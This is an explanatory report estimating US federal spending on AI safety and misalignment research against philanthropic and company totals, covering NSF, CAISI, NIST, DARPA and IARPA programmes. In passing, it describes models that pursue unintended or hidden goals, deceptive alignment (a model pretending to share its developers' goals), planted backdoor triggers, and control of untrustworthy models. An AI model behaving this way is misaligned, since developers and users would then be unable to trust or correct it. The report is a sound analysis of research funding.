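- the rule for terminated, suspended and reinstated awards
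- a list of award numbers, with the dollars counted from each award in each year

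## Adding up programmes by name

An estimator can list the government programmes meant to make AI safer and add up their budgets, instead of searching for awards. The result is easy to check because each line is a named programme with an amount. The method also covers work that never appears in an award database, such as testing by government staff.

Adding up programmes by name has two main faults. It misses research that agencies fund through general grant competitions. These competitions seem to have supplied at least three-quarters of NSF's money for trustworthy AI in the years that the Federation of American Scientists studied. It also counts a programme's whole budget because of its stated purpose, even if most of the projects turn out to be about something else. Both faults affect the count of Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, an NSF programme whose call for proposals describes misalignment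 almost exactly.

### Safe Learning-Enabled Systems

NSF launched its Safe Learning-Enabled Systems programme in February 2023. A learning-enabled system is one with a machine learning component, such as a self-driving car. NSF planned to spend $10 million on the programme in each of fiscal years 2023 and 2024, according to its call for proposals (*Safe Learning-Enabled Systems*, 2023). "Foundation" projects could receive up to $800,000 for up to three years, and "Synergy" projects up to $1.5 million for up to four. NSF expected to fund at most five Foundation and four Synergy projects a year, which would total $10 million if each received the maximum.

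Part of the $20 million was private. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) recommended a $5 million grant to NSF for the programme. NSF also names Good Ventures as a partner, but that foundation pays for many of the grants Open Philanthropy recommends, so the two names probably refer to one contribution. The federal share of the plan was therefore about $15 million.

The call lists "competently achieving unintended objectives" among the undesirable behaviours that researchers should prevent. The agent that dodges every enemy and runs past the coin is an example. The call also mentions methods for inspecting a model's internal logic to find behaviour that ordinary testing would miss. It excludes research on securing systems against adversaries, so the programme should contain little of the security work that makes up much of robustness research.

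Other conditions in the call suited control engineering better than misalignment research. Every applicant had to define the safety of the whole system precisely, state the conditions under which it would hold, and offer techniques for establishing how far the system met the definition. Synergy projects also had to include an experiment on an actual learning-enabled system. These requirements are harder to meet for someone who suspects that a language model has learned the wrong goal than for an engineer who wants a drone to stay below the ceiling, because nobody has a precise description of the right goal. The call didn't exclude misalignment projects, though, since it accepted empirical evidence as well as mathematical proof.

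### What the first-round projects study

NSF chose 11 projects for the first round and gave them $10.9 million. The table groups them by stated aim, based on the one-paragraph summaries NSF published with the announcement.

| Institutions | Problem the researchers want to solve | Group |
|---|---|---|
| Wisconsin–Madison | Models that meet data unlike their training data | Robustness |
| Virginia Tech, UC Berkeley | Power systems that fail in rare or unexpected events | Robustness |
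| Pennsylvania, UC Berkeley | Systems that meet conditions their designers did not foresee | Robustness |
| Virginia | Self-driving software that fails in rare traffic scenarios | Robustness |
| Princeton | Robots and self-driving cars that act unsafely with nothing to stop them | Guarantees or monitoring |
| Michigan, Arizona State, Ohio State | Reinforcement learning that lacks safety guarantees | Guarantees or monitoring |
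| Pennsylvania | Reinforcement learning that lacks precise safety constraints | Guarantees or monitoring |
| Illinois, South Carolina | Autonomous systems that meet unexpected changes and unknown obstacles | Guarantees or monitoring |
| Nebraska–Lincoln, Augusta | Autonomous systems whose safety nobody can verify | Guarantees or monitoring |
| Harvard | Generative AI that strays from its intended behaviour | Misalignment |
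| UCLA, Illinois | AI programs that fail unexpectedly, discriminate or depart from human values | Partly misalignment |

Only the Harvard project is mainly about misalignment, and even that depends on reading "intended behaviour" to include intended goals. Its researchers want to build checks and fail-safes for systems like ChatGPT, with theoretical assurances that these will work. Alignment with human values is one of the UCLA project's several aims, so the project would count if any aim can qualify it, but probably not if only its main aim can.

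The other nine projects concern either robustness or guarantees and monitoring for systems that mostly act in the physical world. These two groups overlap. The Illinois project, for instance, deals with unexpected obstacles and could be in either, but moving it would not change the number of misalignment projects.

The robustness project led by Nikolai Matni at the University of Pennsylvania illustrates what most of the money funds. Mallon (2023), in *GRASP Faculty Members Awarded Two Inaugural NSF SLES Grants*, describes a four-legged robot on a search-and-rescue mission over unpredictable ground. Before deployment, the researchers train it on varied environments and the worst conditions they can think of. After deployment, the robot must recognise situations unlike its training, and then balance staying safe against collecting data for the next version. Matni also wants a theory of which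 data are most useful for safety, since one slip on a patch of oil could teach a robot far more about falling than a day of walking on flat ground.

The robot in this project has the right goal at every stage. It falls because it lacks experience with oil, and better training would make it more competent. The same training would also help a robot that was competently looking for the wrong thing.

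Augusta University's *Foundations of Qualitative and Quantitative Safety Assessment of Learning-enabled Systems*, which describes the Nebraska and Augusta project, defines safety as protecting a system from accidental failures so that it avoids hazards such as hitting other vehicles, bicycles and pedestrians. An autonomous car could fully meet that definition and still take its passenger to the wrong destination.

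Among the projects that don't state misalignment as an aim, Princeton's has the strongest case for being useful against it. The researchers are developing a supervisor that continuously monitors a robot and intervenes when necessary. It could stop the robot from driving into someone, whether the robot had misjudged the distance or was pursuing a bad goal. It would help less with the coin agent, which breaks no safety rule by running to the end of the level.

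NSF's summaries do not give the amount for each project. The average is about $990,000, but amounts vary. Arizona State University's *Safe Distributional-Reinforcement-Learning-Enabled Systems* lists $750,000 from October 2023 to September 2027 for the university's part alone. An estimate based on the programme's name would count the whole first round as misalignment spending. If the Harvard project received the average, about 9% of the round went to misalignment, or 18% with the whole UCLA project included.

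The researchers' backgrounds support the same conclusion. NSF's grantees met other AI safety researchers at the University of Pennsylvania on February 26, 2025, and most of them came from control theory, formal methods or cyber-physical systems (machines that software controls), according to the *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025). The participants sorted definitions of safety into three kinds, which concern a system's physical state, its resistance to adversaries and its effect on the people around it, but not its goals. The closest they came to addressing goals was saying that a model should count as unsafe if it gives correct predictions for the wrong reasons, which would describe the coin agent during training.

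### The second round and the end of the programme

Applications for the second round closed on January 16, 2024. At least three projects received awards, and two of them have a known amount.

| Second-round project | Amount | Aim |
|---|---|---|
| New Hampshire | $1,499,417 | Robots that learn safe behaviour from people and help older adults stay at home |
| Georgia Tech and Cornell | $400,000 to Georgia Tech | Autonomous systems that withstand extreme events |
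| Purdue | – | Finding and repairing faults in self-driving vehicles |

Purdue's researchers search an enormous space of traffic scenarios for ones that lead to collisions, then diagnose which part of the vehicle's software is at fault. They plan to test repairs in simulation and on physical vehicles, according to the abstract on CPS-VO, a website for researchers in cyber-physical systems. The project is robustness research, like the first-round project at Virginia.

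The Georgia Tech and Cornell project combines control theory, formal methods and research on groups of autonomous machines, according to CPS-VO's *Improving Safety by Synthesizing Interacting Model-based and Model-free Learning Approaches*. Its lead researcher at Georgia Tech, Kyriakos Vamvoudakis, wants a learned model to predict how well a safe plan will work and then adjust the machine's actions. Georgia Tech's example is a drone that must hold its course in strong wind and avoid a telephone pole without waiting for a human. Malikopoulos and Vamvoudakis (2025) describe experiments with robotic cars in a scaled-down city. The project belongs with the work on guarantees for control systems.

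The University of New Hampshire's *Learning Safe Policy from Human Demonstrations to Support Robot-Assisted Aging-in-Place* is harder to classify because it gives little information beyond its title and funding amount. Learning from demonstrations can be a form of reward learning, and the project is at least partly about misalignment if the researchers use it to find out what people want. But if they use demonstrations because showing a robot how to hand someone a glass is easier than programming it, the project is ordinary robotics with a safety requirement.

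The two known amounts total $1.9 million, less than a fifth of the $10 million planned for the round. The other projects could include more work like Harvard's, so the first round's share is the best available guide to the second round's.

The programme appears to have ended with that round. The NSF web page for *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* is now marked "Archived" and names no successor. The 2025 workshop report called for a new research programme on AI safety, arguing that companies give safety a lower priority because it is hard to make money from. The new programme would combine formal methods, machine learning theory, research on large models and the study of how people interact with AI. It would cover a wider field than the first programme and probably have more room for misalignment research.

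NSF still funds misalignment research through its general competitions. One example is Scott Niekum's award, *Characterizing the Meaning of Human Preferences for AI Alignment*. According to its abstract, future systems must demonstrate that their "goals and behaviors" reflect their users' intentions. The title's prefix, "RI: Small", means that it is a small grant from the broad Robust Intelligence programme. If the $599,969 lasts three years, it provides about $200,000 a year. The Harvard project adds roughly the same amount to the narrow count, so counting only safety programmes would miss about as much money in this one award as it would capture from the first round of Safe Learning-Enabled Systems.

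The list can miss defence money in the same way. Vamvoudakis also received $480,000 from the Army Research Office for algorithms that help autonomous machines make decisions in conflict, according to Georgia Tech's *AE Professor’s Research Aims to Improve Decision-Making in Artificial Intelligence*. The work deals partly with opponents who try to disrupt a system, so some of it might belong in a broad count, but the grant isn't listed under any AI safety programme.

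Although NSF no longer takes applications, researchers are still spending the money. If each round followed the planned mix of Foundation and Synergy projects, and each project runs for its maximum length, a round costs about $2.8 million a year while all its projects are active. Both rounds were fully active in fiscal year 2026, for a total of $5.7 million, of which about $4.3 million was federal. On the same assumptions, federal spending falls to $3.3 million in 2027, $1.1 million in 2028, and then zero. Obligations would fall much earlier than spending, because NSF planned to make standard grants.

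### A platform and a bill

The National Deep Inference Fabric, Northeastern University's $9 million interpretability platform, is a single NSF award but large enough to list by name. NSF quotes its programme director saying the platform will help researchers explore what makes large language models "safe and secure". The project will also train graduate students and provide teaching materials. Assuming the award is spread over five years, it adds $1.8 million a year to the middle count.

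A named amount in a bill needs more caution. For fiscal year 2024, a House subcommittee proposed up to $20 million for NSF research on AI explainability, which largely overlaps with interpretability. The corresponding Senate committee only encouraged NSF to study AI transparency and gave no figure, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking AI Provisions in FY 2024 Appropriations Bills*. Neither the proposal nor the encouragement provided any money. Counting the House figure as a programme would add more to the middle count than the platform, the rest of NSF's named safety work and CAISI combined.

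### Defence and intelligence programmes

Several programmes at DARPA and IARPA have aims close to AI safety. The table shows which count each programme belongs in, based on its stated aim.

| Programme | Aim | Count |
|---|---|---|
| GARD (Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception), DARPA | Protect machine learning from inputs designed to deceive it | Broad |
| AIQ (Artificial Intelligence Quantified), DARPA | Provide mathematical guarantees of what an AI system can do | Broad |
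| SABER (Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness), DARPA | Test the security of military AI | Broad |
| CLARA (Compositional Learning-And-Reasoning for AI Complex Systems Engineering), DARPA | Combine machine learning with logical reasoning that people can check | Broad, arguably middle |
| TrojAI, IARPA | Detect hidden behaviour that an attacker has planted in a model | Broad, arguably middle |
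| SAFRON (Safe and Assured Foundation Robots for Open Environments), DARPA | Provide assurance for robots that run on large general-purpose models | Middle |

None of these programmes belongs in the narrow count. GARD, SABER and TrojAI are about attackers, and AIQ is mainly about knowing how far to rely on a system's abilities. CLARA might count as interpretability research, since a chain of logical steps is much easier to follow than the arithmetic inside a neural network.

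TrojAI is the most useful of these for misalignment. A model with planted behaviour works normally until it meets a particular trigger, and a model with a hidden goal might also behave well until it has an opportunity to pursue it. In both cases, investigators have to find a danger that ordinary tests would not reveal. But an attacker usually chooses a specific trigger, and researchers can practise on examples they plant themselves, whereas investigators have less idea what to look for when a goal emerges by accident in training.

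SAFRON's goal is closer to that of misalignment research. DARPA asked for proposals in October 2024, and Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Wanted* (2024) describes the purpose as letting military leaders use sophisticated robots for crucial jobs without worrying about "erroneous and dangerous results". That phrase covers both a robot that misunderstands an order and one that understands it but does something else. Only the second would be misaligned, so the programme fits the middle count better than the narrow one.

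The best source for DARPA's yearly amounts is the budget justification it sends to Congress, which lists many programmes separately, with past spending and the new request. Announcements are a poor substitute because they often give only a single contractor's award or a ceiling for the whole programme. IARPA is harder to include because its budget is classified.

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, compares $84 million to the cost of "a medium-sized DARPA project". Over four years, such a project would cost $21 million a year. Three running at once would cost $63 million a year, almost fifteen times the federal part of Safe Learning-Enabled Systems. The real figures could be well below that, because DARPA also funds small exploratory projects. But leaving these programmes out of an estimate will make its broad total too low, perhaps by half, while hardly affecting its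 narrow total.

### CAISI's $15 million and NIST's $55 million

CAISI, the government's AI testing office, had about $15 million in fiscal year 2026, according to IFP. Its parent institute, NIST, had at least $55 million for AI. The two figures overlap, but neither fully includes the other.

Congress directed $55 million to NIST, including up to $10 million for CAISI. IFP starts from that $10 million and adds part of a $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, which pays for technology projects at federal agencies. The loan covers fiscal years 2025 and 2026, so half of it, $5 million, counts toward each year.

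| Money for fiscal year 2026 | Amount |
|---|---|
| NIST's AI work outside CAISI | $45 million |
| CAISI's appropriation | $10 million |
| CAISI's share of the loan | $5 million |
| Total | $60 million |

The first two lines make up the $55 million and the last two the $15 million. Adding these figures together would count CAISI's appropriation twice. Even the $60 million total is slightly uncertain, because the law sets a minimum for NIST and a maximum for CAISI.

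*NIST Receives $55 Million for AI Safety Standards and Research* (Almeida, 2026), an article from a company that sells grant-writing software, also splits the money into $10 million for CAISI and $45 million for AI research. But it says the $45 million includes model testing by the "AI Safety Institute", which is CAISI's old name. A reader could easily conclude that two offices were doing the work, each with its own safety budget.

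A smaller problem is that if NIST repays the loan from later appropriations, counting both the loan and the repayment would count the same money twice. IFP also notes that the fund approved the money mostly for creating evaluation tools, testing models and safeguards, and developing good practice for federal agencies that use AI, which is a narrower purpose than CAISI now has.

CAISI does not publish how much of its spending goes to research, but IFP's cost estimate for a fully equipped CAISI gives a rough guide.

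| Work | Yearly cost | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Developing evaluations and standards | $24.6 million | 47% |
| Monitoring AI and running evaluations | $13.7 million | 26% |
| Sharing findings, international standards and work with industry | $10.2 million | 20% |
| Bringing AI expertise into government | $3.5 million | 7% |
| Total before support staff, computing and contracts | $52.0 million | 100% |

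Support staff, computing, outside contracts and other costs bring IFP's full estimate to as much as $84 million a year.

Developing a new evaluation is often clearly research. IFP calls building tests for planted behaviour and for resistance to attack "an open research problem". Running an existing evaluation on a new model is closer to routine testing, which research statistics usually exclude. But the distinction is not sharp, because a model's score can depend heavily on the software around it. Evaluators therefore have to experiment to find out what the model can do, and they may read hundreds of pages of its reasoning to learn why it failed.

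Applying the 47% to CAISI's actual budget gives about $7 million for research. Including the monitoring and running of evaluations raises this to $11 million. Both figures depend on a small CAISI dividing its effort as a large one would. IFP expects most of the early technical work to go into building evaluations, so the true research share may be somewhat higher than 47%.

Probably much less of the money concerns misalignment. The core evaluations that IFP lists for a small CAISI deal with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, weaknesses in computer security, Chinese government propaganda and planted behaviour. These are dangers of misuse, attack or foreign influence. IFP says CAISI should work with interpretability and control researchers, but gives no separate cost for either field.

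A narrow count could still include a small team at CAISI. IFP estimates that one technical employee costs about $350,000 a year, including overhead, so four people testing models for unintended goals would cost about $1.4 million. A reasonable range for CAISI's contribution is therefore zero to $1.4 million. The upper end is more than Safe Learning-Enabled Systems adds to the narrow count.

CAISI's budget may also differ from what its work costs. According to IFP, NIST's leaders have discretion over roughly 70% of its main research account of about $1.1 billion, so they could give CAISI more without a new law. Other agencies could lend CAISI staff and keep paying their salaries, so the budget would understate the cost. They could also pay CAISI to evaluate models for them, so the same dollars might appear in two agencies' totals. IFP also supports a bill to create a foundation through which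 companies and charities could help fund CAISI's activities. If it passes, an estimator will also have to separate private money from federal money there.

IFP calculates that a limited version of the office needs $26 million a year, so the $27 million the President requested for 2027 would pay for little beyond basic evaluations and standards.

### The AI Action Plan's research programme

*America's AI Action Plan*, which the Trump administration published in July 2025, recommended that DARPA lead a programme with CAISI and NSF on interpretability, control and robustness against attack. "Control" can mean keeping an AI system from doing harm even if its goals are wrong, so the programme could include a good deal of misalignment research. With the budget of a medium-sized DARPA project, it would probably be the largest federal source of such research.

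The plan provided no money. It tells agencies what they "should" do, as IFP points out, and is not legally binding. CAISI could not have contributed much from its own funds. It had $15 million in 2026, and IFP estimates that even with $26 million it would lack the capacity to work with DARPA. A fully equipped office could spare a small team, which would cost only part of the $3.5 million a year that IFP sets aside for bringing AI expertise into government.

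The official totals don't show whether anyone else paid for the programme. The National Science and Technology Council states that the $2.8 billion requested for AI research in 2026 supports the plan's priorities, but the President sent that request to Congress more than two months before the plan appeared. The Council seems to have linked the request to the plan afterwards, and the $2.8 billion is not evidence of new money for interpretability or control.

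Existing defence programmes do not fill the gap. DARPA announced GARD in 2019 and asked for SAFRON proposals in 2024, so neither can be a response to the plan. CLARA is more recent and, like the plan, promotes systems that people can understand, but it is not aimed at control or at resisting attackers.

Almeida reports that in February 2026 NIST's CAISI launched an initiative on standards for AI agents, which includes research on how to authorise an agent to act on someone's behalf. That research is mostly about security, and Almeida gives no separate budget for the initiative. A month earlier, NIST and MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the government, had announced a $20 million effort to set up AI centres for manufacturing and for the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. The centres are for using AI, so they add nothing to a narrow or middle count.

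It is unclear whether DARPA has started the joint programme under another name. Until the joint programme has its own line in a budget document, an estimator should enter zero for it and add any relevant DARPA programme separately.

### Yearly dollars under the three counts

The final table compares the civilian programmes by estimated federal spending in fiscal year 2026. For Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, the low end of the narrow range includes only the Harvard project. The high end adds the UCLA project and assumes that the second round had the same share of misalignment research as the first. If NSF's cuts at Harvard ended that project, the low end would be zero.

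The middle count includes all of Safe Learning-Enabled Systems because safety is its declared purpose. A stricter rule would include the programme's robustness projects only in the broad count, lowering the middle total by one or two million dollars. NIST's funding outside CAISI adds at most $45 million to the broad count, since some of that money may go to AI research unrelated to trustworthiness.

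Defence programmes have no amounts in the table, so the middle and broad totals are both incomplete. One medium-sized DARPA programme, at $21 million a year, would more than double the middle total if it belonged there.

| Programme | Narrow | Middle | Broad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Learning-Enabled Systems | $0.2–0.8m | $4.3m | $4.3m |
| National Deep Inference Fabric | $0 | $1.8m | $1.8m |
| CAISI, research only | $0–1.4m | $7–11m | $7–11m |
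| NIST's other AI work | $0 | $0 | Up to $45m |
| GARD, AIQ and SABER | $0 | $0 | Not included |
| CLARA and TrojAI | $0 | Not included | Not included |
| SAFRON | $0 | Not included | Not included |
| Action Plan's joint programme | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| **Total of the amounts shown** | **$0.2–2.2m** | **$13–17m** | **$13–62m** |

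## Published estimates of the federal share of AI safety funding

Federal agencies spent an estimated $13–17 million on the civilian programmes in the middle count in fiscal year 2026. Calculating the federal share of all AI safety funding also requires a total that includes philanthropy and companies. Stephen McAleese's *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* (2023), last updated in January 2025, is one of the few published counts with both a federal amount and a total. The federal share is 9% in his figures for 2024. It falls to about 3% after corrections for private money, and below 1% if only misalignment projects count as federal safety research.

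### The 9% figure for 2024

McAleese counts research meant to reduce risks from advanced AI, especially threats to humanity's survival. He leaves out work on fairness, privacy, disinformation and jobs. Most of his data come from the grant databases of philanthropic funds, and he posted these figures for 2024 in the comments on his article:

| Funder | AI safety funding, 2024 |
|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | $63.6m |
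| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $13.2m |
| NSF (Safe Learning-Enabled Systems) | $10.0m |
| OpenAI's Superalignment Fast Grants | $9.9m |
| Future of Life Institute | $5.0m |
| Long-Term Future Fund | $4.0m |
| AI Safety Fund, set up by AI companies | $3.0m |
| Manifund and others | $2.5m |
| **Total** | **$111.2m** |

NSF's $10 million is 9.0% of the total and the only government money in the table, which lists nothing for DARPA, NIST or NSF's ordinary grant competitions. The $10 million is the amount NSF planned to spend, not a sum of awards.

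A reader posted an earlier table in the same comments that gives a total of $189 million for 2024, with only $5 million (2.6%) for NSF. The total includes $30 million for AI companies and $20 million for a British government taskforce. The reader did not explain the lower NSF figure.

The federal share in McAleese's own figures is too high because the NSF line includes private money. Open Philanthropy paid a quarter of the planned cost, or $2.5 million a year, which leaves $7.5 million of federal money. That is 6.7% of the total, or 6.9% if the table also counts the $2.5 million in its Open Philanthropy line.

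The table also omits what AI companies spend on their own safety researchers, which McAleese estimated separately for OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind and a smaller firm, Conjecture. He multiplied the size of each safety team by a typical salary, then doubled the result to cover computing, offices and other costs. For OpenAI, he assumed 5 to 20 people at about $600,000 each. His estimate for the four companies totaled $32 million a year, with a range of $19–54 million. The doubling is a rule of thumb based on two non-profits, whose total expenses were 1.6 and 3.3 times their wages. Multiplying by 3.3 instead of 2 would raise the total to about $53 million.

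McAleese's figure for Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, is probably much too low. According to the organisation's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), it committed $168 million in 2024 to technical AI safety, security and building up the field, more than two and a half times McAleese's figure. One likely reason for the gap is that he used the public grants database. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a digest from a platform for funding charitable projects, notes that the database omits some very large grants and that its totals change as staff add older ones.

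The next table applies these corrections one after another. The last row counts only the misalignment part of the NSF programme, using the 9–18% share from its first round, and removes the rest from the total.

| Version of the 2024 estimate | Federal | Total | Federal share |
|---|---|---|---|
| McAleese's table | $10.0m | $111.2m | 9.0% |
| Without private money in the NSF line | $7.5m | $111.2m | 6.7% |
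| With companies' own safety teams | $7.5m | $143.2m | 5.2% |
| With Coefficient Giving's own figure | $7.5m | $247.6m | 3.0% |
| With only misalignment projects from NSF | $0.7–1.4m | about $239m | 0.3–0.6% |

Each of the first four shares is the funding for a programme made up mostly of robotics and control engineering, divided by a total for research on risks from advanced AI. McAleese judged the programme by its synopsis and expected it to cover robustness to attack, anomaly detection, interpretability and "maybe deceptive alignment", in which a model only pretends to share its developers' goals. But the call for proposals excluded research on securing systems against adversaries, and only one or two of the 11 first-round projects were about misalignment.

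The last row has the opposite problem, because its numerator is narrower than its denominator. Private funders also pay for training programmes, forecasting and policy work. Open Philanthropy's 2023 grants, for instance, included $6.9 million for Epoch, a group that studies trends in AI. If half the private money went to misalignment research, the federal share would be roughly 0.6–1.1%.

### Academic research: $220,000 or $64 million

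Some federal money reaches AI safety through university researchers who win ordinary grants. McAleese estimates the total academic contribution at between $220,000 and $64 million a year. His best guess, before adding the NSF programme, is $1 million.

The lower bound includes only academics connected with effective altruism, a movement that seeks the most effective ways to do good. Its donors paid for much of the early work on AI safety. The upper bound adds everyone else's contribution. McAleese's guess is near the lower bound because he wanted to count only research those donors did not fund, and he thinks they fund most of the university groups he lists. He also left out teaching and campus buildings, although both help train safety researchers.

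The $1 million guess is below both the midpoint of the bounds ($32 million) and their geometric mean ($3.8 million), which is a common choice for such a wide range. It reflects a judgement that most academic work on related subjects hardly counts.

McAleese's estimate of $1 million a year for all of academia also looks low by 2026. Niekum's and Goelz's NSF awards on human preferences would together provide about $400,000 a year, or two-fifths of that amount, if each lasts three years. McAleese's estimate isn't a federal figure either, since he discusses British as well as American research funding.

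McAleese's total of $11 million for 2023 includes $10 million from NSF. The total combines two standards, because he counted the whole NSF programme but counted other academic research only to the extent that it bears on advanced AI. Counting only 9–18% of the NSF programme would reduce the total to $1.9–2.8 million, and up to a quarter of the NSF part was private money.

### Does a heavy discount leave anything?

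McAleese cites an opposing argument from Gavin Leech's *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large* (2020), which estimates that 84,000 to 103,000 academic computer scientists work on AI. Leech argues that some research that makes systems more capable also makes current systems safer, and that some research on the safety of current systems will help with far more advanced ones. Even if only a small fraction of academic work both makes current systems safer and helps with advanced ones, and each hour of it is worth much less than an hour of deliberate alignment research, the total could match what the dedicated field produces.

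Leech writes the relevant fraction of academic AI research as

$$R = C \times O_1 \times O_2 + S \times O_2$$

where $C$ is the share of research on capabilities, $S$ the share on the safety of current systems, $O_1$ the part of capabilities research that also helps with current safety, and $O_2$ the part of current safety research that also helps with advanced AI. He then values each unit of this work at 80% less than a unit of research aimed directly at advanced AI.

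If, using invented values, $C$ is 90%, $S$ is 5% and both overlaps are 10%, then $R$ is 1.4%, or 1,260 full-time researchers among 90,000 academics. After the 80% discount, they are equivalent to 252 dedicated researchers. For comparison, Leech cites a review of the field's work in 2019 that covered about 110 researchers. He warns readers not to trust his model's averages and invites them to enter their own values.

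Most of the replies to Leech accept the argument's structure but dispute the discount. One commenter thought that alignment "probably requires really focused attention", so people trying to do something else would seldom help with its core problems. He guessed that the dedicated field does about 70% of the useful work. In the example above, academia's 1,260 researchers would then be worth 47 dedicated ones, a discount of about 96%. Another commenter was unsure whether lacking the right motive makes work 10% or 98% less useful.

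To calculate the effect on federal spending, suppose a quarter of the researchers work in the United States, each costs $200,000 a year, and the federal government pays for 40% of them, the share of basic research McAleese says it funds.

| Discount | Equivalent dedicated researchers, worldwide | Federal contribution |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,260 | $25 million |
| 80% (Leech) | 252 | $5 million |
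| 96% (implied by the first reply) | about 50 | $1 million |
| 98% | about 25 | $0.5 million |

There is some evidence on both sides. Leech lists nine academic contributions from about two decades, including inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a person's goals from their behaviour and is now a standard way of thinking about how AI might learn human values. But he considers two results by dedicated researchers from 2019 alone more important than any of the nine. Critics of the argument point to fields that sound relevant but may not be. One commenter, who works on deploying medical AI, believes that over 90% of research on explaining models' outputs does very little to reveal how the models work. Another argues that mathematical proofs of safety can't yet help much, because nobody knows how to formally define "doesn't manipulate us".

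The Safe Learning-Enabled Systems programme somewhat supports the critics. If a programme whose call for proposals named the problem produced so little misalignment research, general AI grants probably produce an even smaller share. The size of the discount is still uncertain, because a robotics project with another aim may still produce useful findings.

However, this kind of discount does not belong in a spending total. If NSF pays $600,000 for a project that is 20% as useful as dedicated research, it has still spent $600,000. Leech's argument is about how much safety the world gets from academic research, and it could be entirely right even if the government spends almost nothing on work explicitly labeled as misalignment research.

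### The claim of less than $0.1 billion

*A better “Statement on AI Risk?”* (Knight Lee, 2024) proposes an open letter that contrasts about $800 billion in annual US military spending with less than $0.1 billion for making AI aligned and safe. The comparison suggests that the smaller figure is government spending, but neither piece of evidence in Lee's notes is a government total. One is the $10 million budget of the US AI Safety Institute, now CAISI. The other is an estimate that AI safety funding worldwide, from all sources, is between $0.1 billion and $0.2 billion.

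Lee revised the letter as *The AI Belief-Consistency Letter*, which names the sources. The institute's budget comes from a TechCrunch article, and the worldwide range comes from a comment under McAleese's overview, probably the reader's table with the $189 million total. In the revised letter, Lee uses $0.1 billion to argue that the government spends 8,000 times less on alignment than on the military. In a defence of the letter, Lee then compares "alignment funding" of $0.1–0.2 billion with the hundreds of billions spent on making AI more capable, but there the same figure includes spending by philanthropists and companies around the world.

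The estimate that the government spent "less than $0.1 billion" in 2024 is probably right for the narrow count and quite likely right for the middle one, although defence programmes make the middle count uncertain. It is doubtful for the broad count, because the Federation of American Scientists' shares imply that NSF alone spends $80–120 million a year on trustworthy AI. The 8,000-fold ratio is less useful because it treats the upper limit of $0.1 billion as the amount spent. Using the institute's $10 million instead would make the ratio 80,000, and using $1 million of misalignment research would make it 800,000. Lee notes that the institute did not focus on AI taking over, so even the $10 million doesn't measure spending on alignment.

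McAleese's table omits the institute's budget. Adding it would raise the federal share for 2024 from 9.0% to 16.5%, an increase larger than the combined reduction from the first two corrections. But most of the institute's known work concerns misuse and security, so its budget is a poor fit for a total limited to research on risks from advanced AI.

### Total funding since 2024

AI safety philanthropy has grown so quickly that any share calculated for 2024 is out of date. The table below compares the published totals. The third row comes from Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025), which estimates that climate philanthropy in 2023 ($9–15 billion) was about 20 times as large as philanthropy for AI safety and security in 2024.

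| Estimate | Year | Amount | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| McAleese | 2024 | $111m | Philanthropic funds, some company grants, one NSF programme |
| Coefficient Giving, its own grants | 2024 | $168m | Technical safety, security, building up the field |
| Coefficient Giving, implied by its comparison with climate | 2024 | $450–750m | All philanthropy for AI safety and security |
| Manifund, sum of its rows | 2025 | about $566m | Philanthropic funders |
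| Manifund, sum of its rows | 2026, expected | about $1.85bn | Philanthropic funders |

The highest figure for 2024 is almost seven times the lowest. The implied range of $450–750 million is hard to reconcile with the other figures. It would make Coefficient Giving's $168 million only 22–37% of the field, but its share is over 70% in Manifund's figures for 2025. "About 20 times" was a rough comparison in an article for donors, and Coefficient Giving may have included policy work that the $168 million excludes.

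Some money appears twice in Manifund's totals, because large funders give to smaller ones that are also listed. The expected total of $1.85 billion includes $1 billion from Coefficient Giving, which announced that it is on track to commit more than that in 2026, and $250 million from the OpenAI Foundation. The foundation's programme also covers biological threats, cybersecurity and AI's effects on young people, and the foundation had not published a list of grants by November. The total also includes $100 million from Macroscopic, a Swiss funder, but that is the most it plans to give to all its causes, which include animal welfare.

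The forecasts have also changed within months. In August 2026, an earlier version of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* forecast $350 million from Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors, by doubling half a year's growth in a running total on Longview's website. By November the forecast was $200 million, based on a target in a job advertisement that Longview had since removed. The $150 million difference is about ten times the federal middle count.

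McAleese's $32 million appears to be the most recent published estimate of what companies spend on their own safety research. It is surely too low for 2026, since he made it when Anthropic had 164 employees. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* describes safety research moving out of universities and into AI companies and better-funded non-profits. Federal research grants go mainly to universities, so this shift would tend to lower the federal share even if agencies kept their spending constant.

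### The federal share in 2026

Washington's own figures mostly concern single offices. IFP's $15 million for CAISI, for instance, is an operating budget with no total to compare it with. Dividing the estimates for named civilian programmes by Manifund's expected total, with the federal money added to it, gives these shares:

| Count | Federal spending, fiscal 2026 | Share of about $1.85 billion |
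|---|---|---|
| Narrow | $0.2–2.2m | 0.01–0.12% |
| Middle | $13–17m | 0.7–0.9% |
| Broad | $13–62m | 0.7–3.2% |

Only the middle row compares roughly similar things. The narrow row's total includes policy, training and security work that its federal figure excludes. The broad row's federal figure can include research on fairness and privacy, which safety philanthropists mostly don't fund. All three rows leave out defence programmes.

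Another difference is that philanthropists report commitments, which may last several years, while the federal figures are estimates of one year's spending. For example, Coefficient Giving recently recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, a laboratory that studies how to control untrustworthy models. If the average private commitment in 2026 lasts two years, yearly private spending from these grants is about $925 million and the middle share rises to 1.4–1.8%. Another $500 million from companies would lower a middle share of 0.8% only to about 0.6%.

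It is fairer to compare the narrow federal estimate with private grants that are clearly for misalignment research. Redwood's grant provides about $35 million a year. Coefficient Giving also approved $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation under Geoffrey Irving, which is $40 million a year if spread over an assumed four years. The narrow federal estimate of $0.2–2.2 million is 0.3–2.8% of the combined total of federal funding and these two grants. Any other private money for misalignment research would lower that share.

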